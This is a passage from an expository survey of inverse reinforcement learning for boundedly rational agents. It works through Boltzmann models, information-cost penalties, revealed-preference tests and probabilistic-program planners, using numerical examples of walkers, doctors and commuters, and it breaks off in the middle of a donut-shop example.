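# Inferring the preferences of agents with limited computation

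## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and what a limit on thinking changes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from a record of what they do. Roboticists and AI researchers use it to learn a task from demonstrations when nobody can write down the task's goal precisely, and cognitive scientists use it to model how people infer one another's intentions. Economists have a closely related approach called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both.

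An analyst can see what a person does, but not what they want or how they reason from that to an action, so the analyst has to assume something about the reasoning. The usual assumption is that people choose about as well as anyone could, apart from random mistakes. This is implausible for someone playing chess or crossing an unfamiliar city. Researchers in a smaller line of work instead assume that the person looks only a few moves ahead, or stops searching after a while, and then infer what the person must want to have acted as they did.

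### States, rewards and planners

The standard framework is the Markov decision process. The demonstrator (the person or agent under observation) is in some state $s$, such as a position on a map, and takes an action $a$. The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ is a numerical statement of what the demonstrator wants, with a value for each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for every step of delay. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and following it from state $s$ is worth

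$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward $R$ and looks for the policy with the highest value. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the inverse problem of finding the reward from behaviour that is assumed to be optimal.

Inferring people's preferences is more useful than copying their behaviour when circumstances change, because the behaviour depended on the old circumstances. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has hardly varied, so it is hard to tell from past data what Danes would do under a lower one. Economists instead inferred car buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax and calculated what buyers with the same preferences would do under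 other rates. Such predictions depend on having inferred the preferences correctly.

The reward inferred from an agent's behaviour depends on the assumed link between reward and policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy, $p(R)=\pi$. The planner includes all of the demonstrator's skill and irrationality. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with an assumed planner then means inverting $p$. The analyst observes $\pi$ and looks for an $R$ for which $p(R)=\pi$.

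Behaviour rarely determines a single reward function, even when the agent plans perfectly. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats this degeneracy as a key issue and uses a heuristic to address it, choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Misspecification is a separate problem, in which the analyst assumes a planner that the demonstrator does not use and may infer a single reward function that is wrong.

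*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the demonstrator assumed in standard IRL as summing reward over all future steps and picking each action with a probability that grows exponentially with that sum. This rule is called the Boltzmann model. One sweep of the basic method for computing the sum takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. Six quantities with ten levels each already make a million states, so with five actions a single sweep takes about five trillion operations, and the method needs many sweeps. The claim is only that pedestrians behave as if they had done this calculation, not that they do it in their heads. That may be close enough on a familiar street, but it is much less plausible on a hard problem.

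### Putting the limit into the inference

Write $b$ for the bound, meaning any limit on the computation that the demonstrator can spend on a decision. The planner now takes two inputs, the reward and the bound, and returns a policy $\pi_{R,b}$. Given a record of behaviour $D=(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_T,a_T)$, Bayes' rule yields

$$P(R,b\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid R,b)\,P(R,b),\qquad P(D\mid R,b)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{R,b}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

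For every pairing of a reward with a bound $b$, the analyst multiplies the probability of the observed actions given that pairing by the pairing's prior probability, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is joint inference, because the analyst uses the same behaviour to estimate both the reward and the bound. An analyst who cares only about the preference sums the result over all values of $b$. Standard IRL is the special case in which the prior assigns all its probability to "no limit", so no behaviour, however odd, can change that assumption.

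Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the same formula with more unknowns: the agent's utilities, its beliefs, how steeply it discounts delay, and how noisy its choices are. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model the agent as drawing a new bound at every decision from a distribution specific to that agent, and they estimate this distribution together with the reward. This suits a person whose effort varies from one decision to the next, while a single fixed $b$ suits a stable trait.

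### Kinds of limit

Planning depth is the number of future steps that the demonstrator examines explicitly before acting. With depth $h$, the explicit sum of rewards stops after $h$ terms. Later rewards either count for nothing or enter through a rough estimate learned from experience, as in Kim and colleagues' model. Depth differs from discounting, though people often confuse the two and some of the literature encourages this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses "planning horizon" for a discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 3 that is five steps away still counts for $3\times0.9^5\approx1.77$. For someone who looks three steps ahead and has no estimate of later rewards, it counts for zero. Depth also depends on how the analyst divides time into steps. In the highway-driving task that Kim and colleagues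 model, a step lasts 0.2 seconds, so a depth of 12 is 2.4 seconds of foresight.

A search budget limits how much an agent can search rather than how far ahead it can look. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) define the budget as the number of positions an agent may examine before it has to act on whatever partial plan it has. The same budget lets an agent look further ahead in a corridor than in an open field. Where four moves are possible at every step, looking five steps ahead means 1,024 sequences and looking ten ahead means about a million. The difficulty of finding a route therefore matters separately from its length. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a maze that heads for an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the orange one takes a harder search, even though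 the best route has not become longer. A model in which only the true value of an action affects the choice cannot explain the switch.

A model can also penalise thinking without capping it. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) traces this idea to work on bounded optimality, which optimises the procedure for choosing by weighing the quality of the choice against the computation it takes. A related tradition in economics, rational inattention, penalises information instead, with a larger penalty for a more precise signal about the world. A penalty and a hard limit predict different behaviour when the stakes change. Someone who faces a penalty will think longer about a house than about a sandwich, while someone already at a hard limit can't think any longer. The penalty also affects inference, because doubling every reward now changes behaviour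 unless the penalty doubles too.

Limited attention restricts what an agent considers when planning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans over a subset $C$ of the objects on the road. A subset is worth the real value of the plan it leads to, minus one point for each object in it, and drivers may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring certain things. In the paper's grid world, a driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car, and slips sideways on ice with probability 0.4. The best policy avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crosses one patch, and a driver with a strong habit crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. The reward is the same for all of these drivers, but an observer who assumes full attention has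 to explain the behaviour some other way, perhaps by inferring that the driver hardly minds hitting parked cars.

### What a bound is not

A person may plan faultlessly from a false belief. Evans and colleagues give an example in which someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. One explanation is that they wanted noodles and did not know the shop was shut. If so, more thinking would not have helped them, but checking whether the shop was open would have. A limit on memory can also cause a false belief, as when someone forgets that the shop closed last month. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models users with bounded memory who act optimally given biased beliefs about the world.

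Bias is a wider term than bounded rationality and covers any systematic departure from optimal choice, whatever its origin. The Alignment Forum post *What are biases anyway* defines it as the way in which a planner differs from the perfectly rational one, and lists bounded rationality as one entry alongside prejudice, weakness of will and several more. One bias that a person could keep after a week of reflection is taking $100 today over $110 tomorrow while preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, name both risk aversion and myopia as systematic biases. Only myopia sounds like a shortage of computation, and even that word often refers to steep discounting.

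Slips in carrying out a plan differ from mistakes in the plan itself. Alanqary and colleagues illustrate this with forgotten keys. A person who takes one step out of the house and turns back has probably made a mistaken movement. If they get as far as the bus stop before turning back, they more likely made a plan that left out the keys. Random error can explain one wrong step, but it is a poor explanation for twenty steps in the same wrong direction.

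### Two cafés

A small example illustrates nearly all of this. A walker starts 2 steps from café A and 5 steps from café B. An observer does not know which café the walker values at 3 and which at 1, or whether the walker looks 3 steps ahead or without limit. The observer treats these two unknowns as independent and gives each option a prior probability of one half. The walker knows where both cafés are, does not discount future rewards, and does not mind walking. One time in ten, the walker mistakenly goes to the café that their plan did not favour.

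They walk to A.

Una, an observer, assumes that people look ahead without limit. She expects a walker who prefers A to go to A with probability 0.9, and a walker who prefers B to go to A only by mistake, with probability 0.1.

- Prefers A: $0.5\times0.9=0.45$
- Prefers B: $0.5\times0.1=0.05$

The total is 0.50, so her probability for "prefers A" is $0.45/0.50=0.90$.

Doug is unsure how far ahead the walker looks, so he has four hypotheses, each with a prior of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The hypothesis that changes his inference is that the walker prefers B but looks only 3 steps ahead. B is outside that range, so this walker plans to go to A, because a café worth 1 is better than no café. The walker therefore goes to A with probability 0.9, the same as a walker who prefers A.

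| Prefers | Looks ahead | Prior | Chance of walking to A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 steps | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| A | no limit | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| B | 3 steps | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| B | no limit | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The products sum to 0.70. Doug's probability for "prefers A" is $(0.225+0.225)/0.70\approx0.64$, and his probability for "looks 3 steps ahead" is also 0.64. The walk counts heavily against only one hypothesis, that of a far-sighted agent who prefers B, and leaves the other three equally probable.

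Some days later the same walker starts from a second place, where both cafés are within 3 steps, and goes to B. Look-ahead makes no difference here, because either kind of walker can see both cafés. A walker who prefers B goes there with probability 0.9, and one who prefers A goes there with probability 0.1.

Una multiplies her earlier products by the new chances.

- Prefers A: $0.45\times0.1=0.045$
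- Prefers B: $0.05\times0.9=0.045$

She is back at 0.50. In her account one of the two walks must have been a slip, and she cannot tell which.

Doug does the same with his four products.

| Prefers | Looks ahead | Product so far | Chance of choosing B | New product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 steps | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0.0225 | 0.083 |
| A | no limit | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0.0225 | 0.083 |
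| B | 3 steps | 0.225 | 0.9 | 0.2025 | 0.750 |
| B | no limit | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.0225 | 0.083 |

The new products sum to 0.27. The probability of "prefers B" is therefore $(0.2025+0.0225)/0.27\approx0.83$, and the probability of "looks 3 steps ahead" is $(0.0225+0.2025)/0.27\approx0.83$. The second walk gave Doug direct evidence only about the preference, because walkers with either level of foresight behave alike there. But if the walker prefers B, the earlier trip to A is hard to explain unless the walker could not see as far as B.

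A limit on thinking can therefore look like a preference. Una calculated 0.90 correctly, but she assumed a planner that the walker may not have had, and more of the same data would have made her estimate worse. If the walker had instead repeated the original walk to A, Una's estimate would have reached $0.405/0.41\approx0.99$ and kept rising with further repeats. Doug's would have reached $0.405/0.61\approx0.66$, and no number of repeats could have taken it past two thirds, because a lover of A and a short-sighted lover of B behave the same way from that starting point.

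The other lesson is that varied situations can separate the two. Observing one walk from a better-chosen starting point was enough, whereas observing the same walk repeatedly would never have been. Doug still needed a short list of possibilities, and he allowed only two reward functions and two planners. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the planner is unrestricted, every reward function is compatible with whatever the walker does.

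## The first models: limited thinking as random error or as a cost of information

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people search until they find an option that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. It is hard to express mathematically, because people who picked the best option after allowing for the effort of looking would be solving a harder problem than the one that was already too hard for them. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, avoid this problem by assuming that people cannot reason about their own limits and search at random until their resources run out. An observer can then calculate how probable each outcome is for a given amount of searching. For example, suppose someone draws from an urn of ten balls numbered 1 to 10, puts each ball back, and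 keeps track of the highest number so far. The chance of having seen the 10 is 10% after one draw, 52% after seven and 90% after twenty-two.

Early IRL researchers adopted a choice rule that does not model this kind of search. The rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, gives every option $x$ a positive weight $w(x)$, and a person picks $x$ with probability $w(x)/\sum_{x'}w(x')$.

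### The Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model is Luce's rule with weights that grow exponentially with value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{\beta\,Q(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{\beta\,Q(s,a')\}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how reliably the person picks the better action. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and $\beta=2$, the person takes the better one with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx0.88$. At $\beta=0$ the choice is a coin flip, and at $\beta=5$ the person takes the better action more than 99% of the time. The economist Daniel McFadden showed that the same formula results if people add random noise from a particular distribution to each action's value and then pick the action with the highest total.

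Only the product of $\beta$ and the values affects behaviour, so a careless person with a lot at stake looks the same as a careful person with little at stake. An analyst who fixes $\beta$ at the wrong number will get at least the scale of the reward wrong. The model also assumes that the frequency of a mistake depends on how much value it loses, regardless of how hard it was to work out which action was better. At $\beta=2$, a mistake that loses 1 unit of value happens 12% of the time, and one that loses 3 units happens about 0.25% of the time.

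Ramachandran and Amir added noise of this kind to IRL in 2007 with a method called Bayesian IRL. The analyst starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on the demonstrator's behaviour, using exponentiated values as the likelihood. An odd action then makes a reward function less probable without ruling it out, which improves on methods that assume perfect choices. But the analyst still has to compute $Q$ for each reward function by planning with no limit on computation, which implies a demonstrator who works out every value exactly and errs only in choosing an action.

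Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole trajectories in 2008. Their method, maximum entropy IRL, starts from features of the routes people take, such as miles of motorway or number of turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the demonstrator's average features. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the averages allow. In a world without chance events, this works out as

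$$P(\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\Big\{\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big\},$$

for a trajectory $\tau$, which is the form that Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use for the Boltzmann model.

The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. Suppose that turning left at a fork leads to a single route worth 1, and turning right leads to ten routes worth 0 each. With $\beta=2$, the action-by-action formula gives a probability of 0.88 for turning left, because it values each turn by the best route that follows. The trajectory formula gives $e^2/(e^2+10)\approx0.42$, because it counts each of the ten routes on the right separately. If an analyst saw someone turn right slightly more often than left, the action-by-action formula would therefore imply that the person preferred the routes on the right, and the trajectory formula would imply that they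 preferred the one on the left.

A related criticism goes back to Luce's rule itself, under which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. Adding fifty dishes to a menu makes the best one harder to find, but under the rule the relative odds of choosing the soup or the salad remain unchanged.

### The same formula from a price on information

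So far the exponential is a convenient description of error. Ortega and Braun derive it from a trade-off instead. They start with a default policy $p_0$, which is what the person would do without thinking about the case at hand, and charge the person for moving away from it. They require the cost of a change to depend only on probabilities, to add up over successive stages, and to be higher for less probable events. Only a logarithm meets these requirements. The average cost is then proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the person chooses $p$ to maximise

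$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x)\;-\;\frac1\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The first term is the expected value of the choice and the second is the cost of information, with $1/\beta$ as its price. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ equal to a constant $\lambda$, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to one:

$$U(x)-\frac1\beta\Big(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}+1\Big)=\lambda\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}.$$

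When the default gives every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann formula. In the example with values 1 and 0 and $\beta=2$, someone who sticks to the default gets 0.5 on average, with no information cost. Someone who always takes the better action gets 1, minus an information cost of $\tfrac12\log2\approx0.35$, which leaves 0.65. The Boltzmann policy gets 0.88 on average, minus a cost of 0.16, which leaves 0.72. It does better than always taking the better action because it lowers the information cost by more than it lowers the average value.

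The default matters as much as $\beta$. Suppose habit alone would lead the person to take the worse action 90% of the time. With the same values and $\beta$ as before, they would now take the better action only 45% of the time. An analyst who assumed an even default would conclude that the person valued the worse action about 0.1 more than the better one.

For a sequence of decisions, Ortega and Braun apply the penalty at each step and work backwards from the end, so the value of a state includes the penalties for later thinking. They also allow a different $\beta$ at each step. This method gives the maximum entropy policy if the default is uniform, $\beta$ is constant, the problem has a fixed length and every state offers the same number of actions. The fork with ten poor routes does not meet the last condition, and a walker whose default is an even split at each junction goes left 88% of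 the time after all.

An analyst who ignores such a penalty can rule out the agent's true reward. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe a ship's captain who can sail to port A, worth 10, port B, worth 5, or port C, worth 1, past shark-infested waters worth −100. The best route to A is narrow. The captain is under heavy mental load, expects to make errors, and takes a more forgiving course to B. Under the standard objective, only the narrow route to A is optimal for the captain's true reward, so IRL that assumes an optimal demonstrator excludes that reward, no matter how much data it has.

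The derivation establishes little about computation. It shows that Boltzmann behaviour is the best policy for someone whose cost of information takes exactly this form. That cost depends on the person's initial and final probabilities, not on the work needed to get from one to the other. Picking the one right combination out of a thousand costs $\log1000$ (times the price) whether a label on the safe gives the number or the person has to derive it from a page of algebra. Ortega and Braun leave it to future research to connect this cost to the time and memory that algorithms need. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) treats the same term as "a generic proxy for information processing costs", or as a limit on how much information can pass from a decision to the body that carries it out.

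Ortega and Braun connect the Boltzmann model to one actual procedure. They prove that drawing $\alpha$ samples and keeping the best gives nearly the same distribution as a Boltzmann choice with inverse temperature $\alpha$, with an error bound that shrinks exponentially as $\alpha$ grows. This result is weaker than it sounds, because both distributions put nearly all their probability on the best option when $\alpha$ is large. The guarantee is therefore strongest where there are hardly any mistakes to compare.

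The two models can differ a lot in other cases. Someone who draws three samples from an even mix of options worth 1 and 0 gets the better one 87.5% of the time, very close to the Boltzmann figure at $\beta=2$. If the better option is worth 10 instead, the sampler still finds it 87.5% of the time, because the chance of drawing it doesn't depend on its value, while the Boltzmann chooser almost never misses it. An analyst who fitted a fixed $\beta$ to low-stakes choices would therefore take the sampler's mistakes at high stakes as evidence that the person didn't care much about the larger prize.

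### Separate prices for acting, believing and updating

A single temperature covers every kind of imperfection. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, split it up. Their general framework divides the parameters of a planner into those the analyst fixes and those the analyst infers. An analyst can therefore fix the reward and ask how limited a person seems to be, or fix the limits and recover ordinary IRL. Their main example is an agent who cannot observe the state of the world directly and who maximises

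$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\lambda_{\text{act}}C_{\text{act}}-\lambda_{\text{model}}C_{\text{model}}-\lambda_{\text{update}}C_{\text{update}}.$$

Each $C$ is an average KL divergence and each $\lambda$ is its price:

- $C_{\text{act}}$ measures how far the agent's choices depart from a default policy, such as clinical guidelines.
- $C_{\text{model}}$ measures how far the agent's picture of how the world works departs from a neutral reading of the evidence. When departures are cheap, the agent drifts towards models in which things turn out well, which Jarrett and colleagues call optimism.
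- $C_{\text{update}}$ measures the surprise involved in adapting to new beliefs. An agent with a high price here finds surprises costly.

Their simulation shows why the split matters for preferences. A doctor sees patients who are equally likely to be ill or healthy, and can order tests that are 70% accurate and cost 1 each. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 36. An unbiased doctor declares a patient ill after three positive tests in a row, when the probability of illness is about 93%. Two biased doctors stop after two positive tests, when the probability is about 84%. One is optimistic and reads too much into the tests. The other reads them correctly but is averse to surprise, so settles for less evidence.

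Jarrett and colleagues applied Bayesian IRL to both doctors, assuming their thinking had no limits. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a correct one. The inferred ratio was 2.70 (±0.31) for the optimist and 2.60 (±0.29) for the doctor averse to surprise. These estimates understate how much both doctors care about misdiagnosis and do not distinguish between them. When the researchers instead fixed the reward function at its true value and inferred the parameters describing each doctor's limits, they could tell the two doctors apart.

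Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, to study when clinicians ordered MRI scans. They set the reward themselves: each scan subtracted 1, and reaching 90% certainty added 2.5. The fitted penalty for departing from neutral knowledge was 3.86 for all patients, compared with 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They interpret this as clinicians being much less optimistic about the higher-risk groups, in line with medical knowledge.

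The three large numbers have similar effects. If one model of the disease implies a value 2.5 higher than another, a penalty weight of 3.86 makes an agent favour it by a factor of 1.9. At 602 the factor is 1.004, and at 2,265 it is 1.001. The clinicians in all three groups are therefore nearly neutral, and only the difference from 3.86 is substantial. Jarrett and colleagues call their parameters an "as-if" interpretation, not a claim about how clinicians think. The agent in their model still solves its whole planning problem, and is penalised only for the information in its choices and beliefs.

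### A test for costly attention

All of these models assume a particular cost formula. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean asked in 2015 whether one could test for costly attention without assuming a formula. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents their test as an IRL method.

The agent faces several environments, labelled $m$, that differ only in the rewards $r_m(x,a)$ for taking action $a$ when the true state is $x$. In each one the agent decides how carefully to look, receives a signal and then acts. The analyst knows the true state and sees the action, but never sees the signal. From many repetitions the analyst learns $p_m(x,a)$, the probability that state $x$ and action $a$ occur together, and $p_m(x\mid a)$, the probability of the state given the action. Caplin and Dean's condition of No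 Improving Action Switches (NIAS) is that, for every environment $m$ and every pair of actions $a$ and $\bar a$,

$$\sum_x p_m(x\mid a)\,\big[r_m(x,\bar a)-r_m(x,a)\big]\le0.$$

In words, the agent makes good use of what it has learned. When it took $a$, it could not have done better on average by always taking some other action.

To compare levels of attention across environments, write $G_m(l)$ for the best average reward that the agent could get in environment $m$ with the information it revealed in environment $l$:

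$$G_m(l)=\sum_a\max_{\bar a}\sum_x p_l(x,a)\,r_m(x,\bar a).$$

The condition of No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC) requires that there be information costs $z_m\ge0$ such that, for all $l$ and $m$,

$$G_m(m)-z_m\;\ge\;G_m(l)-z_l.$$

The agent could not gain by swapping its attention in one environment for its attention in another. An agent that maximises reward minus some cost of information could have produced the data if and only if both conditions can hold together.

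Suppose an inspector sorts parts, half of which are faulty, and earns 1 for each correct call on ordinary days and 10 on special days. The inspector is right 70% of the time on ordinary days and 90% on special days. On ordinary days, the extra attention needed to reach 90% would have earned another 0.2 per part. The inspector did not make that effort, so it must cost at least 0.2. On special days it earned another 2 per part and the inspector did make it, so it must cost at most 2. These data only place the cost between 0.2 and 2. If the accuracies had been reversed, the cost would have to be at least 2 and at most 0.2, which is impossible, so the inspector would fail the test.

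That example relies on knowing what the inspector earns, which lets the analyst bound the information cost. An analyst who knows the cost can likewise bound the utility. When both are unknown, the test rules out little. Constant utility with zero cost always passes, and the inspector with reversed accuracies would pass too if the analyst allowed that ordinary days might matter more to them. Krishnamurthy suggests requiring the inequalities to hold by a margin, which removes the trivial answers but leaves a set of possible preferences. Data from a single environment reveal nothing about the cost.

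*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) extends the test to agents that gather evidence step by step, lose some utility with each observation and choose when to stop. The one-shot test still applies because an agent's whole sequence of observations can be treated as a single signal. The analyst does not need to know what the agent observed or even when it stopped. The paper also develops versions of the test for choosing between hypotheses and for searching a set of locations, and it bounds the test's error rates when data are limited.

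When the agent is choosing between hypotheses, their method for picking a single answer from the set of possible ones estimates its misclassification costs with up to 95% accuracy. But the analyst already knows the cost of each observation, which makes the problem much easier. "Optimal" also has a narrow meaning in these results. The analyst can check only that the agent's strategy in each environment beats the strategies it used in the others, because no other strategies were recorded.

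### Equal values, unequal searches

Modeling limited thinking as a cost of information suits an inspector who could look more closely. It fits less well when an agent can see the whole map but cannot work out the route. Jacob and colleagues describe such an agent in a maze, which gives up the orange star for the blue one when the route to orange is just as short but harder to find.

The Boltzmann formula has no term for that difficulty. If the orange star is worth 1 more than the blue one and $\beta=2$, an agent goes to the orange star with probability 0.88 in both the easy maze and the hard one. Suppose an analyst who does not know the values watches ten runs in each maze. The agent goes to the orange star every time in the easy maze and to the blue star every time in the hard one. The model has to use one probability for all twenty runs, and the best fit is 0.5, so the analyst concludes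 that the agent does not care which star it reaches.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets the temperature vary by replacing the constant $\beta$ with a function of the state, so that people can be more reliable in some states than in others. This would help if the agent in the hard maze chose at random, but it can't explain an agent that reliably picks the worse star, because for any positive $\beta$ the better option is more probable. A default policy that favours blue in hard mazes would reproduce the behaviour, but the analyst would then have to say which mazes are hard, which requires a model of the search. Jacob and colleagues instead replace the temperature with a search budget.

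### Errors that repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan defend the exponential but apply it differently. They attribute the problem to the assumption that mistakes are independent. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends only on the current state, so once the reward is known, past behaviour doesn't help predict what someone will do next. In their example, a commuter has three routes to work, of which B is the shortest, but takes route A four days in a row. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence.

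People have habits, and Laidlaw and Dragan list limited computation among the causes. Their Boltzmann policy distribution treats the person as having picked a whole policy at the outset:

$$P(\pi)\;\propto\;\exp\{\beta\,J(\pi)\},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of following $\pi$. This serves as a prior over policies, and each action updates it by Bayes' rule.

The effect appears in a simplified case where an agent chooses each day between a good route worth 1 and a bad route worth 0, with $\beta=2$. A policy is a fixed probability of taking the bad route, $J$ is the average value per day, and all such probabilities are weighted equally before the exponential is applied. The model initially gives the bad route a probability of 34%. If the agent takes the bad route on each of the first four days, that probability rises to 79% for the fifth. The ordinary Boltzmann model gives 12% in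 both cases.

Real problems have far too many policies to enumerate, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the state and a list of random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each list defines a different policy. The training favours policies that earn a high return and differ from one another. The program then infers which lists fit a person's actions so far. In a small grid world where an agent carries apples around an obstacle, a few observed actions are enough to predict which way around it the agent will go next time.

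They tested the model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. It predicted real people's actions far more accurately than the ordinary Boltzmann model, which in some environments did no better than a random baseline. It learned from less than three minutes of a person's play, yet did about as well as a model trained on much more data to imitate people. With a simulated human partner, an AI player using the new model cooperated better than one using the ordinary Boltzmann model.

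The experiment is good evidence that human errors persist over time, but not yet evidence about inferring preferences, because the reward in Overcooked was known from the start. Laidlaw and Dragan say only that they hope a better model of behaviour will lead to better inferences about reward. The model also doesn't explain which problems will cause mistakes. Its prior still depends on the true return of each policy, so without observations of anyone in the hard maze, it gives higher probability to policies that reach the orange star there.

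Recognising habits also makes preferences harder to infer. In the earlier example of a daily choice between two routes, an analyst who does not know which one the commuter prefers might start by giving each possibility a probability of one half. After four days of route A, the ordinary Boltzmann model gives a probability above 99.9% that the commuter prefers A. The policy version gives 79%, because a person who prefers B may simply have fallen into the habit of taking A. In this simplified case, more days on route A can never raise the policy version's figure above 88%, which the ordinary model reaches after a single day.

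## 2015 and 2016: programs that simulate a short-sighted or mistaken planner

Someone who smokes every day while trying to quit also repeats an error. Evans and colleagues use this case to argue that a model can predict behaviour well and still misidentify preferences. After watching the person for a year, an analyst can predict their smoking almost perfectly. But an analyst who can only explain failures as random slips will find too many for that explanation, and will wrongly conclude that the person prefers to smoke.

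Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman proposed writing the flawed decision procedure as a computer program. The analyst runs it with many combinations of preferences and flaws to see which would have produced the observed behaviour.

### Two functions that call each other

The program has two functions. The first chooses an action, favouring those with higher expected utility. The second calculates an action's expected utility by simulating what happens next, calling the first function to predict the agent's later actions. In an optimal planner these predictions are correct. A small change to the second function produces an agent that mispredicts its own later actions.

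Evans and colleagues wrote their programs in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. Such languages let programs make random choices and include general methods for inferring the likely causes of an outcome. The analyst therefore has to describe a planner's flaw only once and doesn't need to derive a new inference method for it.

The main flaw the paper models is time inconsistency, which means making plans and later abandoning them. The agent uses hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets how steeply the agent discounts. This produces the reversal between \$100 and \$110 described earlier. With $k=1$ and steps of one day, \$100 today counts as 100 and \$110 tomorrow counts as 55, but \$100 in 30 days counts as 3.23 and \$110 in 31 days counts as 3.44. The exponential discounting of the standard framework never causes such a reversal,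 because each extra day of delay shrinks both sums by the same factor.

People may or may not see the reversal coming. A naive planner assumes that its later self will weigh rewards as it does now, while a sophisticated planner knows that it won't. In the notation used so far, both follow

$$\pi(a\mid s,d)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a,d)},\qquad Q(s,a,d)=\frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a',d+1)\big],$$

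where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent expects to take there. The naive planner predicts $a'$ using $\pi(\cdot\mid s',d+1)$, and the sophisticated planner uses $\pi(\cdot\mid s',0)$. When the time comes to act, both use $d=0$, so only the sophisticated planner predicted correctly.

An agent can also be wrong about the world. The program represents the agent's beliefs as probabilities over possible states and updates them by Bayes' rule as the agent makes observations. The analyst infers the reward, the beliefs, $k$, $\beta$, and whether the agent is naive, is sophisticated or does not discount at all. Evans and colleagues gave each of these an independent uniform prior over a limited range. They divided the continuous quantities into a grid and computed the posterior exactly by enumerating the combinations.

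### Lunch, with a donut shop on the way

In the paper's main example, a person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book that Evans and Stuhlmüller wrote with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, gives the map in code. The nearest donut shop is 4 steps away, and a second branch of the same chain is 5 steps away. A vegetarian café is 7 steps away by the direct route, which passes the second donut shop, or 9 by a detour that avoids it.

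The original model gives each restaurant an immediate utility for the food and a delayed one for how the person feels afterwards. A single reward on arrival is enough to show the mechanism, so in this example a donut is worth 9, the café is worth 20, $k=2$, and the walkers make no random mistakes.

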